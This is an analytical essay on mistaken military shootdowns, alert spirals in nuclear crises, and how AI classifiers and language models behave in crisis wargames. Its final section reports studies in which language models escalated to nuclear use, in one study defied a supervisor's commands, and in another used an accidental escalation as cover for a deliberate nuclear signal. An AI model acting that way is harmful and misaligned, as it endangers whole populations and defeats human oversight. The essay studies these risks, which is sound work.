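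The Kuwaitis had good reason to expect an attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* notes that an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before. A former pilot told the magazine that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft, and that flying without a working transponder does not in itself show hostile intent. As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have published inquiry findings, so it is still unclear what the pilot thought he was shooting at and who had authorised him. If one pilot did shoot down all three aircraft, the losses may well count as a single misclassification.

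In the most recent case, a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, after the IRGC had launched drones and missiles towards merchant ships and American forces. A preliminary assessment quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) attributes the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) describes this assessment as the military's first public explanation. The pilot survived, and it is unclear whether anything hit his aircraft.

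| Case | Alert | Authority to fire | What the shooter got wrong | Part played by automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian helicopter, February 2019 | Air fighting with Pakistan | Unknown | Took a friendly helicopter for a threat | Unknown; the helicopter's IFF was reportedly off |
| PS752, January 2020 | Highest level, after Iran's own missile attack | Probably delegated further down than usual, but not to the operator | The airliner's direction, then its type | Small; a person chose the label, using a misaligned display |
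| USS Gettysburg, December 2024 | Under attack; red, according to Eyer | The captain already held it | Took two fighters for cruise missiles | Large; faulty IFF and data links, which the crew trusted |
| Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026 | Iranian drones attacking | Unknown | Took allied fighters for a threat | None reported |
| F-16 near Hormuz, December 2026 | After drone and missile attacks | Unknown | "Incorrect targeting" | Unknown |

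### Authority, expectation and equipment

PS752 is a poor example of the danger of delegating authority to fire, because the rule already required approval and the operator fired without it. A physical lock that needed a code from headquarters might have saved the airliner, but it would also have left the launcher useless against a real attack while communications were down.

The Gettysburg case gives more support to the idea that the arrangement of authority mattered. The captain could fire unless the admiral stopped him, so confusion on the carrier led to a launch. If the captain had needed the admiral's approval, the same confusion would probably have delayed the shot, and somebody on the carrier already knew the jet was friendly. Patriot's automatic and semi-automatic modes differ in a similar way. But the ship was built to stop missiles that can leave a crew only seconds to respond,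 so a rule requiring approval, though it would probably have protected the fighter, might lead to the loss of the carrier in a real attack.

In all five cases the shooters had strong reasons to expect an attack, so expectation is a plausible cause. This is difficult to prove because nobody can observe how the crew would have judged the same track on a quiet day. PS752 provides the best evidence, since the error made an ordinary departure look like the threat the operator had been warned about all night.

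Degraded equipment works together with the crew's expectations, so the two are not rival explanations for a mistaken shootdown. A misaligned screen or a failed IFF set leaves the crew unsure what it is tracking, and a crew that expects missiles is more likely to conclude that it is a missile. High alert can also cause equipment problems, as it may have done by overloading the Iranian network. Other problems, such as the Gettysburg's software faults, existed before the alert.

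On present evidence, the expectation of attack, combined with poor identification, explains these shootdowns better than formally widened authority does. This conclusion rests mainly on the PS752 and Gettysburg cases, because the rules in force in the other three are not public. It is also a reason to repair IFF sets and approval channels rather than tighten authority, since repairs, like better sensors, don't make missed attacks more likely.

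### The shots nobody fired

All five shootdowns happened on high alert, but this does not show how much the alert raised the risk, because launchers are mostly loaded, manned and pointed at the sky when somebody expects an attack. Nobody has published the share of encounters between friendly aircraft and ready launchers that take place on high alert. If the share is 95% and the alert has no effect on the chance of a mistake, five independent shootdowns would still all happen on high alert 77% of the time. If the share is only half, the chance falls to 3%, and the pattern would be real evidence that high alert raises the risk.

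The list of cases is also selective, omitting, for example, the Azerbaijani airliner that Russian air defences damaged near Grozny in December 2024 during a Ukrainian drone attack. More seriously, the list is biased towards shootdowns because they leave wreckage and lead to inquiries, while a crew's decision not to fire is usually recorded only in a brief log entry.

Decisions not to fire can easily go unreported. The Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire. Central Command's first statement mentioned only the aircraft that the ship had shot down, and the third jet became public through an investigation prompted only by the shootdown. If the crew had held fire against all three jets, there might have been no public account. Near misses sometimes reach the press in other ways. The Maritime Executive reports that a German frigate nearly shot down an American drone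 over the Red Sea in February 2024.

Only partial counts exist of how often ships on high alert avoided mistaken shootdowns. According to a chart in the Gettysburg investigation, the Houthis had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times since October 2023. Over 30 US warships took part in sustained combat over about two years, and the Gettysburg's is the only known shootdown of a friendly aircraft by an American warship in that campaign. So high alert on its own seldom led to a mistaken shootdown, even though some of the same IFF faults existed on other ships. The 200 attempts can't be used to calculate an error rate, however, because that requires a count of the friendly aircraft flying near the ships.

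How many times the launcher's crew held fire before shooting at PS752 depends on whether its radar was on. Iran says the launcher was on standby, which normally means the radar is off, from its move at 4:54 until 6:07. On this account, PS752 was the first departing airliner that the misaligned radar could have detected, and the crew fired at it. The Government of Canada doubted that a unit on the highest alert would have sat inactive for over an hour. If the radar was on, the crew held fire on four other airliners that took off on similar paths after the move.

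The second version, if true, would help considerably in identifying the cause, because the alert and the misalignment would have been the same for all five flights. The investigators thought the operator had very likely been in touch with his superiors about the earlier flights, and the superiors may have told him that those aircraft were civilian. The main difference for PS752 would then have been that he had lost contact with them. But this is an inference about conversations, and nobody outside Iran has seen a record of them. The growing strain of a long night could also have made a difference.

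Calculating the rate of mistaken shootdowns would require a record of every friendly or civilian aircraft that came within range of a ready launcher, including those that nobody considered shooting at. For each aircraft, the record would need to show the threat level, who could authorise fire, which identification equipment was working, how the crew labelled the aircraft, and whether they fired. Analysts could then compare crews on the same alert with different authority, or the same ship with and without working IFF. They would also need to count attacks that crews failed to engage, because otherwise the strictest rules would always look best.

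Mistaken shootdowns alone are too rare to show whether a higher alert level causes them. At Patriot's rate in Iraq in 2003, 100,000 friendly flights would produce about five losses. If a higher alert level doubled the rate, another 100,000 flights would produce about ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wrong labels are far more common than mistaken shootdowns, so counting them would give an answer much sooner. Modern systems already record much of this information, as the Vincennes's did, but Iran has not given outside investigators access to the SA-15's recorders.

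## How one side's alert can raise the other's

A false alarm can lead directly to a mistaken launch, but it can also lead to war more slowly. One side puts its forces on alert by mistake, the other sees the preparations and responds with its own, and to the first side these seem to confirm the original alarm.

### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. In the version that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), a man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence. The F-16 pilot who fired on a Patriot radar in 2003 was in a similar position, except that the radar belonged to his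 own side.

Schelling found that fear of the other side's fear adds nothing if both sides calculate rationally. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being attacked by surprise −0.5. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or accident. If that chance is 20% on both sides, both still do better to wait. If it rises above 50% on one side, the other does better to strike first, and then both attack. The probability of war therefore either stays the same or jumps to certainty, rather than rising gradually through mutual suspicion.

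A gradual spiral happens only if fear makes people more likely to shoot without deciding to. Nervousness can have this effect, and so can a warning system, even when the leaders are rational. A side that thinks an attack has become more likely will lower its decision threshold and so have more false alarms. In Schelling's model a false alarm can set off a real attack, so the other side is in more danger and lowers its own threshold too. The thresholds stop falling if the strengths of the two sides' responses to each other, multiplied together, come to less than 1.

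Both sides end up worse off than if they had agreed to be less sensitive. If they are equally likely to attack deliberately, the model implies that they should give up warning systems altogether. That conclusion assumes that a false alarm leads directly to an attack, but American and Soviet procedures put several steps between the two. Schelling also found that one side's higher alert can instead make the other more careful. An opponent on higher alert is harder to surprise, so attacking him by mistake would have worse consequences for the attacker.

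### Bracken's ratchet

In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, the political scientist Paul Bracken traced the spiral to military organisations rather than leaders' calculations. He argued that in 1914 each European army's mobilisation prompted the next, and that the alerts "acted like ratchets", able to move towards war but not back. By the 1980s, American and Soviet intelligence monitored each other's forces and even each other's warning systems, so the two arsenals had in some respects become "a single gigantic nuclear system". Going on alert also removes some of the checks that limit overreaction in peacetime.

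Bracken thought a single fault was less likely to start a nuclear war than it had been 25 years earlier. He worried about several warnings arriving together during a crisis, as they did on the night of 5 November 1956. Britain and France were attacking Egypt, and Moscow had threatened them both. American officers in Europe heard of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a planned exercise. General Andrew Goodpaster, at the White House, reportedly feared that the warnings might set off NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes.

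The swans reported as jets had also caused the Turkish air force to go on alert, and the message about the jets mentioned that alert. An officer who took the alert as further evidence would have counted the same sighting twice.

In another of Bracken's examples, from April 1978, an alert was followed by de-escalation. Two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, from where they could have hit bomber bases with very little warning. The Strategic Air Command raised the alert at several bases and dispersed its aircraft, to "let the Soviets know that we know". The submarines soon went back to their usual positions. Bracken argues that in a crisis the same dispersal might look like preparation for an attack. This is plausible, but his evidence that forces respond automatically is weaker than he suggests. He writes that American missile and submarine bases switched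 to a higher alert during the false alarm of November 1979, but Defense Secretary Brown told President Carter otherwise.

### A simple branching model

In a simple illustrative model, each alert causes an average of g further alerts on the other side, though nobody has measured g. One false alarm then leads to an average of g alerts, those lead to g² more, and so on. The expected total, including the first alarm, is 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g) if g is below 1 and is infinite if g is 1 or more.

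The last two columns of the table assume that the number of responses to each alert varies at random around its average (a Poisson distribution).

| g | Expected alerts in all | Chance that nobody responds to the first alert | Chance that the chain eventually stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 100% |
| 1 | No finite limit | 37% | 100% |
| 1.5 | No finite limit | 22% | 42% |

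Even at g = 1.5, about two in five chains die out on their own, so a false alarm that died out is only weak evidence that g was low.

The two sides needn't respond equally. Suppose each American alert causes 1.5 Soviet ones on average, but each Soviet alert causes only 0.4 American ones. The chain is still limited because 1.5 × 0.4 is less than 1, and an American false alarm leads to about six alerts in all. If American commanders never responded, the total would be 2.5. One calm side can therefore stop a spiral even if the other overreacts, which is the same condition Schelling found for his thresholds.

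The model's main weakness is that it treats g as fixed. If Bracken is right, g rises with the alert level, and a chain that begins harmlessly can become explosive. If leaders become more careful as war gets closer, g falls. The model also treats starting a bomber's engines and dispersing nuclear missiles as equally serious.

Visible preparations raise g because the other side can respond only to what it detects. Some leaders want their alerts to be seen. President Nixon ordered one in October 1969 as a signal to Moscow and Hanoi, according to Sagan and Suri's *The Madman Nuclear Alert*. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) also describes how American commanders ordinarily answered Soviet military moves with similar ones, partly to show that they were watching.

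Short missile flight times raise g by leaving less time to find out why the other side is moving. A New York Review of Books review of an earlier book by Bracken contrasts the two or three days available in 1914 with perhaps twenty minutes in the nuclear age. Automatic responses also raise g, because nobody has a chance to stop them. Having more observers raises it too. If two countries each respond to an alert 0.6 times on average, g is 1.2. Bracken (2019), in *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World*, counts nine nuclear-armed states and at least eighteen countries with relevant command systems.

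Delay lowers g if officers use the time to check, and direct contact such as a hotline lets them ask the other side. Secrecy also lowers g if the alert goes undetected, but it is less reliable because an alert that the other side half discovers may look like preparation for a surprise attack. Schelling wanted each side to let the other see that it was not preparing one. He also thought that forces able to survive a first strike would reduce the need to react quickly to a possible false alarm.

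### False warnings during the Cuban crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 should have offered the best conditions for a spiral of alerts, since both sides kept forces on alert for about a month. Miles reports in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that Anatolii Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, later called the crisis the only Cold War episode "truly fraught with the potential for a military clash".

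According to Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, a radar station at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported on 28 October that a missile was flying from Cuba towards Florida. No explosion followed. The station had been running a test tape that simulated such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. Two weeks of worry about missiles in Cuba had made the false report easy to believe.

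Both this warning and the sabotage alarm that nearly launched nuclear-armed interceptors from Wisconsin stayed inside the American system, so Soviet forces had little or nothing new to respond to. The interceptors that took off from Alaska were more dangerous because they were going to meet an American aircraft returning from Soviet airspace and could have encountered Soviet pilots. The crisis shows that false warnings can occur at a very dangerous time without causing mutual escalation, but it is weak evidence of how Soviet commanders would have responded to one they could see.

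### The alert of October 1973

The American alert of 1973 was deliberate, and the Soviet leaders saw it. On the evening of 24 October, during the Arab-Israeli war, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Nixon a letter that American officials took as a threat to send troops to the Middle East unilaterally. Nixon had gone to bed, and his chief of staff refused to wake him. Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, and other officials met without him and put US forces on DEFCON 3 at about 11:30 p.m. According to the National Security Archive, the alert was meant to deter a Soviet intervention.

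Kissinger doubted that Moscow would notice the alert quickly enough, but Soviet intelligence reported it very soon. In Washington, American radio was broadcasting the news before the White House called Dobrynin, according to his *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* (1973).

The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner circle, met about five hours after the order. Israelyan, a Foreign Ministry official who attended, described the meeting in The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*. Brezhnev was indignant because he thought his letter had mainly proposed joint action with the Americans. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, wanted to answer "mobilization with mobilization", and the defence minister proposed calling up 50,000 to 70,000 men. Then Brezhnev asked, "What about not giving any response to the American nuclear alert?"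 Most of the others welcomed the idea, and he sent Nixon a calm reply.

In the model's terms, a Soviet letter led to an American alert, but the Soviet Union did not respond with an alert of its own. How reassuring this is depends on why it didn't. Israelyan's main explanation is that the Soviet army was not ready to act. Brezhnev was also about to address a peace congress with more than 3,000 delegates. If the army's unreadiness was the deciding reason, a better-prepared Soviet Union might have followed Andropov's advice. But several of those present also said plainly that they would not risk a war with the United States over the Middle East, which would have been a reason for restraint even if the army had been ready.

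The chain of alerts may have begun earlier. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Multipolar Nuclear Dynamics in the Middle East* (2008), a study in the department's reading room, describes an Israeli nuclear alert on 18–20 October as a reaction to Soviet Scud missiles that Israel suspected of carrying nuclear warheads. According to the study, only chance kept this from leading to a confrontation with Moscow. The study also calls the American alert useless, which fits Israelyan's account that the Politburo had never approved an intervention.

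### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practised its procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The script began with a Soviet invasion of West Germany and ended in all-out nuclear war. Chatham House reports that Soviet forces responded to the exercise by moving nuclear missiles to launch sites, sending missile submarines under the Arctic ice and raising the readiness of air units in Eastern Europe. The alert of one Soviet air army "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons", according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021).

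Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw signs of this alert. His commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces, and Perroots advised him to wait and watch. According to Chatham House, standard procedure would have been to inform their superiors, who might have raised the American alert. In 1990, a panel of presidential intelligence advisers concluded that the officers had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance". *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) includes the panel's report.

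Perroots learned the full extent of the Soviet alert only after the exercise. *A NATO war game had the Soviet Union readying for nuclear war* (Insider, 2021) quotes a memo in which he wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this at the time. The American warning network had not flagged the alert. Better intelligence might therefore have made an American response more likely, which complicates the usual assumption that more information makes both sides safer.

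Historians disagree about how alarmed Moscow was. Chatham House treats the exercise as a near miss and stresses its unfamiliar features, such as new message formats and long radio silences. It also cites a telegram in which Soviet intelligence warned its stations in Western Europe of a NATO alert, and takes the scale of the Soviet response as a sign that leaders in Moscow were involved.

Miles, who worked in the archives of former Soviet allies, thinks the war scare is largely a myth. The evidence that Moscow feared an attack comes mostly from one defector, Oleg Gordievsky, and nobody has found the telegram in the archives. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance, and a spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The next Politburo meeting, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. Above all, the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise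 moved to nuclear weapons. Officers who feared that the exercise was hiding a first strike would be unlikely to have stood their forces down then.

The Soviet alert coincided with the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November. Britain's cabinet secretary thought Soviet commanders would not disturb a national holiday unless they were really afraid. But Miles reports that Soviet missile crews were told to expect a higher risk of attack because of the holiday, not the exercise.

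Miles is more convincing about the leadership, because the timing of the stand-down is hard to explain if Moscow expected an attack. But his case depends partly on the later recollections of Soviet officials, and many Russian files and some American ones remain closed. In 2024, for example, an appeals court upheld the CIA's refusal to give the National Security Archive the original of Perroots's memo.

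But alerts can spiral even if no leader expects war. Miles accepts that some Soviet units raised their readiness, and considers this normal during a large NATO exercise. If matching the other side's moves was normal, so was Minter's question to Perroots. If Perroots had said yes, Soviet commanders would have had to interpret a real American alert during a simulated nuclear war.

### Why the false alarms did not spiral

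Most of the known nuclear false alarms were too short for the other side to react. Officers resolved the November 1979 alarm in six minutes and the 3 June 1980 alarm in 33, because other sensors showed nothing. Bracken imagines that if the second alarm had lasted a little longer, nearly a hundred B-52 bombers would have been heading for the Arctic. Soviet radars might have detected them, though they could not detect crews starting engines on an airfield in Nebraska.

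No known Soviet alert followed either alarm, and American forces did not respond to Petrov's alarm in September 1983, which remained secret until the 1990s. These alarms therefore provide almost no evidence of how either side would have responded to an alert it could see.

Leaders' caution does more to explain why the 1973 alert did not escalate than why the false alarms did not, because most of the false alarms ended before a political leader had to decide anything. Direct contact between the two governments explains less than one might expect. Chatham House notes that nobody used the hotline during Petrov's alarm or Able Archer. The governments exchanged messages in 1973, but one of those messages had prompted the alert.

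### Whether crises make leaders more careful

Sceptics of the spiral argue that leaders become more cautious as war gets closer. Richard Betts, whose work The New York Review of Books discusses, thought it hard to imagine a group of officials coolly deciding on a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Both superpowers had forces that could survive an attack, so striking first would have carried a high risk of national suicide. The Politburo's behaviour in 1973 supports this view, as does a smaller decision in November 1983. Nearly three months after Soviet forces had shot down the Korean airliner, the Politburo decided not to shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace.

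This is a strong reason to doubt that leaders would choose war out of fear, but a weaker reason to doubt that the two sides' alerts could keep raising each other. Officers well below the leadership often order alerts under standing procedures, and each step looks like a reasonable precaution. Leaders' caution helps only if they hear about the chain of alerts in time to stop it.

The good record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The same harmless alarm can show either that the safeguards work or that the system is dangerous, which Sagan has called "the catch 22 of close calls" (quoted by the Hudson Institute). Kimball attributes the absence of war to luck. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) attributes it to a continuously high risk being managed, sometimes only barely, with the help of decision times of hours, which AI may shorten. But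 the absence of war doesn't establish whether the risk was high or low.

If 1962, 1973 and 1983 were three fair tests, all three would have ended peacefully about 5% of the time even if the chance of a disastrous spiral had been 63% each time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record therefore rules out only risks above 63%. By the same standard, Bracken's figure of some 1,500 false alarms handled safely between 1979 and 1982 would put the risk per alarm below about 0.2%. But those alarms came outside any military confrontation between the superpowers, and nearly all ended before any forces moved.

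Individual responses are more informative than the final outcomes. In 1973, 1978 and 1983, one side's move led the other to raise its alert, and then the chain stopped. Counting each response as a move, three of the six moves drew a response, which gives a g of about 0.5. This estimate is very rough. It is biased upward because historians remember these cases partly because somebody responded. It also comes from times when neither side was close to war, so it could be much too low for a crisis in which both were.

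## AI classifiers and language models under crisis rules

In the alarms and shootdowns described so far, the labels came from people or from software with hand-written rules. Patriot's programmers, for example, decided in advance which speeds and flight paths indicated a missile. A learned system gets its rule from examples. Developers give it thousands of labelled cases and adjust its internal settings until its answers match the labels.

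A classifier can label a radar track, and a language model (the software behind chatbots) can summarise intelligence or suggest a response. Both can affect what forces do without controlling a weapon. When a crew's authority depends on the threat level, a label or a threat estimate can be enough to widen that authority.

### How a learned label can go wrong in a crisis

Air traffic in a crisis differs from the data a classifier was trained on. Most recordings of air traffic come from ordinary days, when airliners keep to their corridors and transponders work. In a crisis, controllers close airways and send flights on unusual routes, jamming disrupts IFF replies, and friendly pilots fly low and fast near their own bases. Recordings of real attacks are scarce, so developers may have to simulate attacks, and the classifier may then miss an attacker who does something the simulation left out.

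In the earlier worked example, threat scores averaged 0 for harmless tracks and 3 for hostile ones. If crisis conditions raised a classifier's average score for harmless tracks to 1, false engagements would rise as steeply as they did for the frightened crew. Some crews stay calmer than others, but every copy of a classifier makes the same error in the same conditions, so a navy that used one classifier on thirty ships would be prone to the same error on all of them.

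Confidence scores can become unreliable too. A classifier is well calibrated if 90% of the tracks it rates 90% likely to be hostile turn out to be hostile. Training it on equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks, which is tempting because real attacks are so rare, can make it poorly calibrated. On that mixture, a 90% rating corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9, meaning that a hostile track is nine times as likely to receive it as a harmless one. If only 1 track in 100 is actually hostile, a track with that rating has about an 8% chance of being hostile.

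Anyone who knows the real base rate can correct that error, but a change in how harmless aircraft fly is much harder to correct. In the worked example, with 1 track in 100 hostile, the software would rate a track with a score of 4 as 95% likely to be hostile. If the scores of harmless tracks have risen by one point unnoticed, the true figure is about 36%. A crew following orders to fire at anything rated above 90% would be wrong about such tracks nearly two times in three.

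Another danger arises when one model supplies both the threat level and the labels for individual tracks. Suppose headquarters uses a classifier to count incoming missiles, its batteries use copies of the same classifier to label tracks, and the classifier mistakes a new decoy drone for a cruise missile. Headquarters sees a raid and declares weapons free. Each battery's crew then sees cruise missiles on its own screen, which seems to confirm the warning. The same error is counted twice, which is hard to notice because the screens may show data from different radars.

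If headquarters and a battery each made this mistake independently in 1 case in 100, both would make it together in 1 case in 10,000. If they shared a model, the figure would stay close to 1 in 100. A second model from another company would help, but less if it had been trained on much the same data.

All this follows from how classifiers work, not from recorded accidents. No learned classifier is known to have supplied the label in any of the shootdowns described earlier.

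### Language models in simulated crises

Most of the published experiments use language models, which researchers can test without access to military equipment. In these wargames, a researcher describes a crisis in words, and the model picks an action from a list. Unlike a fielded weapon, the model has no radar or launcher, and no officer reviews its answer. The games can show whether a model's recommendations change with the situation, but not how often a real system would cause an attack.

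In 2024, Rivera and colleagues drew attention to the subject with an experiment in which language models ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and even to nuclear use. The most aggressive was the only one that developers had not tuned with human feedback. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Companies have since replaced most of these models.

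Elbaum and Panter tested whether ordinary users could reduce the escalation. They reran the 2024 game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they chose as a hard test. Each action had a score, from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They varied the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and added short passages to its instructions. They ran each version ten times.

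| Change to the game | Average escalation score per country | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

The unaltered game produced an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per country, or about six nuclear actions for every ten games. With the de-escalation instruction there were none. The countries still became more aggressive over the 14 days, but with that instruction or the lowest temperature setting, their final level of aggression was about 40% lower than in the unaltered game.

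Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that some of the alarming behaviour depended on careless settings. But they used only the version of the game that starts in neutral conditions, not those that start with an invasion or a cyberattack. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that never reacted to anything would get a good escalation score despite missing every attack. And if fewer than fifty added words can cut escalation by more than half, other words can presumably raise it.

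### Deadlines and stated danger

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, nine open-ended and twelve with a deadline. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from verbal descriptions that ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored the moves on a scale where 125 is nuclear signalling, 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 is a threat of strategic nuclear attack and 1,000 is full nuclear war.

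GPT-5.2 changed the most, with its median peak rising from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline, and its win rate from 0% to 75%. It reached tactical nuclear use in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. If the type of game made no difference, a split that uneven would happen only about 0.3% of the time. Claude's median peak stayed around 850 in both types. It won every open-ended game against the other models but only a third of those with deadlines, where it repeatedly predicted that GPT-5.2 would show restraint.

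It is less clear that the deadline was the cause. As Payne acknowledges, the deadlines came with particular scenarios. These included a feared first strike and a threat to the regime's survival, while the open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power, so the deadline games may also have described greater danger. In one of them, GPT-5.2 wrote that "existential framing and time pressure risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations", and six turns later it chose a nuclear campaign. Real crises tend to combine danger with a lack of time, so the joint effect is still worth knowing.

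Payne's games also included accidents that resembled mistaken attacks. The software occasionally replaced a move with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move knew this was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lower-level move it had chosen. Claude sometimes treated its own accident as useful cover for a deliberate nuclear signal. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves, and no model made even a minimal concession.

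*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of stated danger more directly. It gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios with five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. One version added two sentences, the first saying that the crisis endangered the state's survival and the second raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the suggestion of a strike may have mattered more than the stated danger.

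The choice of country made a bigger difference. The models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect the countries' real policies, which the models often cited. Chance also played a large part. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases and mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers in 24%. An officer who asked only once couldn't see this variation. But the most consistent model, Gemini, was also the one that chose nuclear use most often.

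*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had a model advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest against a country without nuclear weapons, and varied how badly the model's side was doing. Launching guaranteed victory with no retaliation. The instructions did not mention casualties and said that the leadership expected to win. The table gives the share of 30 runs in English in which the model launched.

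| Model | Losing badly | Level | Winning easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Three other models launched in at least 83% of runs in every position. Whether Claude Opus launched depended almost entirely on the prospect of defeat. Small changes in wording also had large effects. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet to write out its reasoning in English, its launch rate in the winning position rose from 40% to 93%. When the same English prompt told it to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%.

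GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these 2026 experiments. It launched in every English run of Touchent's game, never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's, and chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. These rates depend heavily on the game, so they can't be used to predict what the model would recommend in a real crisis. A model can look restrained in one test and not in another, so good behaviour in calm scenarios is weak evidence of how it would behave in tense ones. None of the experiments measured how often a model mistakes a harmless event for an attack, the error that matters most here.

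### How readily people accept wrong advice

Militaries usually put a person between the machine's recommendation and the weapon. How much this helps depends on whether the person can tell when the machine is wrong.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could change their answer. After statistical adjustment, the cadets switched to the AI's answer in about 8% of the easier rounds in which it was wrong, and the other participants in about 18%. The study's headline figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower because they also count the rounds in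 which the AI was right.

Training may explain why the cadets did better, but they were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the public's 52%. The adjustment accounts for this difference only roughly.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than automation bias. That figure is doubtful because they say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, yet their 516 cadet trials nearly match the total number of easier trials with AI advice. If they counted all of those trials, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer was recorded as rejecting correct advice. Their historical example of distrust is also doubtful. They write that the Aegis system on the Vincennes identified Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the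 official investigation found only that Aegis had correctly measured the plane's altitude, speed and IFF code.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the advice came from a source described as extensively tested as when it came from one still undergoing testing. The advice in the experiment was right or wrong at random, so the description was no guide to its quality, though relying on such a description is sensible when it is accurate. The cadets might rely in the same way on a classifier's figure of 95% when the true figure is 36%.

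People deferred far more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, a 2024 study by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues. In the first experiment, 135 people saw a rapid series of images with symbols marking enemies or civilians. They then tried to remember which symbol had gone with one of the images and decided whether to fire a missile at that place. A robot agreed or disagreed at random with their first answer. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. They kept some judgment, because they reversed wrong answers more often than right ones. If they had reversed both equally often, accuracy would have fallen to about 46%.

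Much of the gap between 8% and 58% probably comes from whether participants could check what they had seen. In the easier rounds at West Point, the identifying features were visible, whereas Holbrook's participants had only their memory of an image shown for 0.65 seconds. They were also more likely to reverse answers they were less sure of. Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to copy real drone procedures, and neither study put anyone in danger. But a battery crew with an ambiguous track, a dead radio and a minute to decide is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had also learned to trust their system.

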